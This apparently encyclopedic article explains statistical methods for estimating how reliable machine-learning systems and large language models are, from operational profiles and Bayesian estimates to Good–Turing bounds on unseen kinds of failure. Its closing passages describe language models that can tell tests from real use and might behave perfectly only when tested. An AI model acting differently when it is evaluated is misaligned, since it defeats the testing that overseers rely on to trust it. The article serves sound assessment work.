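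A sample of inputs from use gives an estimate of the operational profile, which is the share of inputs that falls in each cell of the input space. Tests on slight variations of known inputs give an estimate of the proportion misclassified in each cell. Suppose 99% of images come from cells in which the network misclassifies 0.1% of variations, and 1% come from cells in which it misclassifies 20%. The failure probability is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.003. The rare cells contribute two-thirds of this, but a test with one typical image from each cell might find no failures.

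*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) places this kind of estimate within a wider safety case, which divides a target for the whole system into targets for its components. In 2020, Zhao, Alec Banks and others published a separate safety framework for deep neural networks that, unlike the cell calculation, uses CBI. The framework combines partial prior beliefs from verification and other development work with the operating record to find the worst-case prediction. An estimate based on cells could help justify those prior beliefs.

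The cells are hard to define for realistic images. A small pixel-by-pixel difference between two images does not guarantee that they show the same thing. The assessor must also avoid counting the same variation twice, once in the operational profile and again within the cells.

Wiesbrock describes a way to build the operational profile for a system that detects obstacles on railway tracks. There are too many combinations of weather, season, track and signal to list a probability for each, so the modeller states how common each condition is and describes the links between conditions, such as higher temperatures in summer. An algorithm completes the joint distribution and draws test cases from it. The result can be no more accurate than the stated frequencies, but other people can check these one at a time.

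Field data can come from "shadow mode", in which a network processes real inputs without controlling anything, so its mistakes cause no harm. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, warn against pooling the data into a single failure probability. Suppose a detector makes 10 mistakes on 9,900 clear-weather images and 5 on 100 images in heavy rain. Pooling gives a failure rate of 0.15%, even though the detector fails on 5% of the heavy-rain images.

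One method keeps a separate Bayesian estimate for each combination of conditions and weights the estimates by how often each combination occurs. In a trial with a detector for people and vehicles, it revealed weak performance and gaps in the data that a pooled model had obscured. The method uses ordinary priors rather than worst-case ones, so the result for a combination with little data still depends on the chosen prior.

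### Applying the statistics to general AI models

Large language models, which power chatbots and coding agents, have no single task. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that their reliability is therefore meaningful only for specified users and conditions of use. A public benchmark score shows how a model performed on selected tasks, which may be harder or easier than the tasks a particular group of users will give it.

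Zhao's example is a customer-support model that answers billing questions. Each demand is a complete conversation about a disputed bill. The company will accept the model only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice. By the classical formula, 119 representative conversations without a serious failure would be enough.

No published study appears to have applied CBI to a general AI model, although the calculation would be easy. Suppose an assessor could defend 90% prior confidence that at most 0.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. The formula for vehicles would then require only 37 conversations without a serious failure. With 10% prior confidence, it would require 254. These numbers are small because the target is modest. The hard part is justifying the prior confidence and the test conditions.

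*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to CBI. The method uses a set of priors instead of one and gives the resulting range of conclusions. It groups tasks into areas such as coding and subdivides these into narrower ones such as coding in Python. Results in one subdivision affect the estimates for related ones. The method also estimates the probability that the model will complete a given number of future tasks without a failure.

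The mix of tasks can change this probability greatly. In their experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly in one reading test and 55.2% in another. If 90% of a user's tasks resemble the first test and 10% resemble the second, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is about 26%. If the proportions are reversed, it is about 0.5%. Both calculations assume that the measured scores are exact and the tasks are independent.

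Models can also give different answers to the same request. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failure rates by running requests repeatedly and treating each response as an independent trial. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) shows why one run per request is not enough. In a comparison of two models, a single run favoured one model on 41 of 80 requests, but repeated runs showed that this model had more than a 75% chance of winning on only 23. Repeated runs measure how much a model's answers vary on the chosen requests, but not how often users make those requests or how the model would respond to requests that the testers left out.

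### Estimating the chance of an unseen kind of failure

Developers can often correct or plan for kinds of failure they have already seen. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how likely the next session is to reveal a new kind. The classical Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If 60 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is about 6%.

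A developer who checks this figure after every session and stops when it looks low enough may stop during a lucky run. Li and colleagues guard against this with a betting argument, in which a gambler bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below u. In the simplest version, with the largest stakes, each session without a new kind multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + u, and each new kind multiplies it by u. As long as the true chance is u or more, the money does not grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum. The developer can stop when the money reaches that level, with 95% confidence that the chance has fallen below u.

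When u is 0.1, this takes 32 consecutive sessions without a new kind of failure, compared with 29 for a classical fixed-length test. But one new kind of failure cuts the money to a tenth, so the full algorithm divides the money among bets with different stakes and starting times.

Li and colleagues tried the algorithm on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 categories of failure. The chance of seeing a new category began at about 15%, and the algorithm needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this chance had fallen below 10%. In another version, an AI judge labelled most of the sessions. This reduced the number of trusted labels to 896 but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943, because the calculation had to allow for the judge's mistakes.

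This method needs no prior, so it is easier to defend than CBI. But a 10% chance of a new kind of failure is a weak guarantee, and certifying a chance below 1 in 1,000 would take at least 3,000 sessions. The bound also counts a trivial mistake the same as a deleted database, and it excludes repeated failures of known kinds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling cannot limit the expected harm from unseen failures if an extremely rare one could do unlimited damage.

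### Conditions that are hard to meet

All these calculations require demands that an assessor can define and judge. A coding agent may work for hours, with each step depending on earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their model to separate tasks in fresh sessions, and say that agents with memory or tools need a different approach. Counting a whole session as one demand avoids some of the dependence but leaves far fewer demands in the record.

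Judging whether the system has failed is also difficult. If a judge misses half of all failures at random, a failure-free record needs to be about twice as long to provide the same evidence. No record is long enough to provide evidence about a kind of failure that the judge never recognises.

The model and its use must also stay the same. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that evidence may no longer apply when a developer changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it consults. The company that runs a model can change any of these without its users noticing. Users may also bring harder tasks once they trust the model with easy ones. Pan and colleagues add that records of AI incidents rarely include the amount of use, which is needed to turn a count of failures into a rate.

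Some users search for failures. Suppose a model fails on one kind of request, which makes up 1 in a million ordinary requests. A test with 100,000 representative requests has a 90% chance of missing the failure. If someone publishes the request and its share rises to 1 in 1,000, the failure rate rises a thousandfold, although the model has not changed. Zhao therefore separates reliability claims from security claims, which need an analysis of what attackers might do.

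Finally, the model must behave in tests as it does in use. A reactor protection system receives the same kind of sensor readings from a good simulator as from the plant, but a language model may be able to tell a test from real use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

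A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and the assessor has to allow for that possibility. Suppose that, before testing, the assessor is 90% confident that a model meets its target and gives a 5% probability to it missing the target but behaving perfectly in every test. Even if failure-free tests rule out every other way of missing the target, confidence cannot exceed 0.9/0.95, or about 94.7%. More tests of the same kind cannot remove this doubt, or the doubt that all the tests are too easy.

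More realistic tests may reduce the doubt. Li and colleagues describe work that runs a new model on past user conversations before its release. These should be harder to recognise as tests than invented conversations, but the recorded users were replying to an older model and cannot react to the new one.
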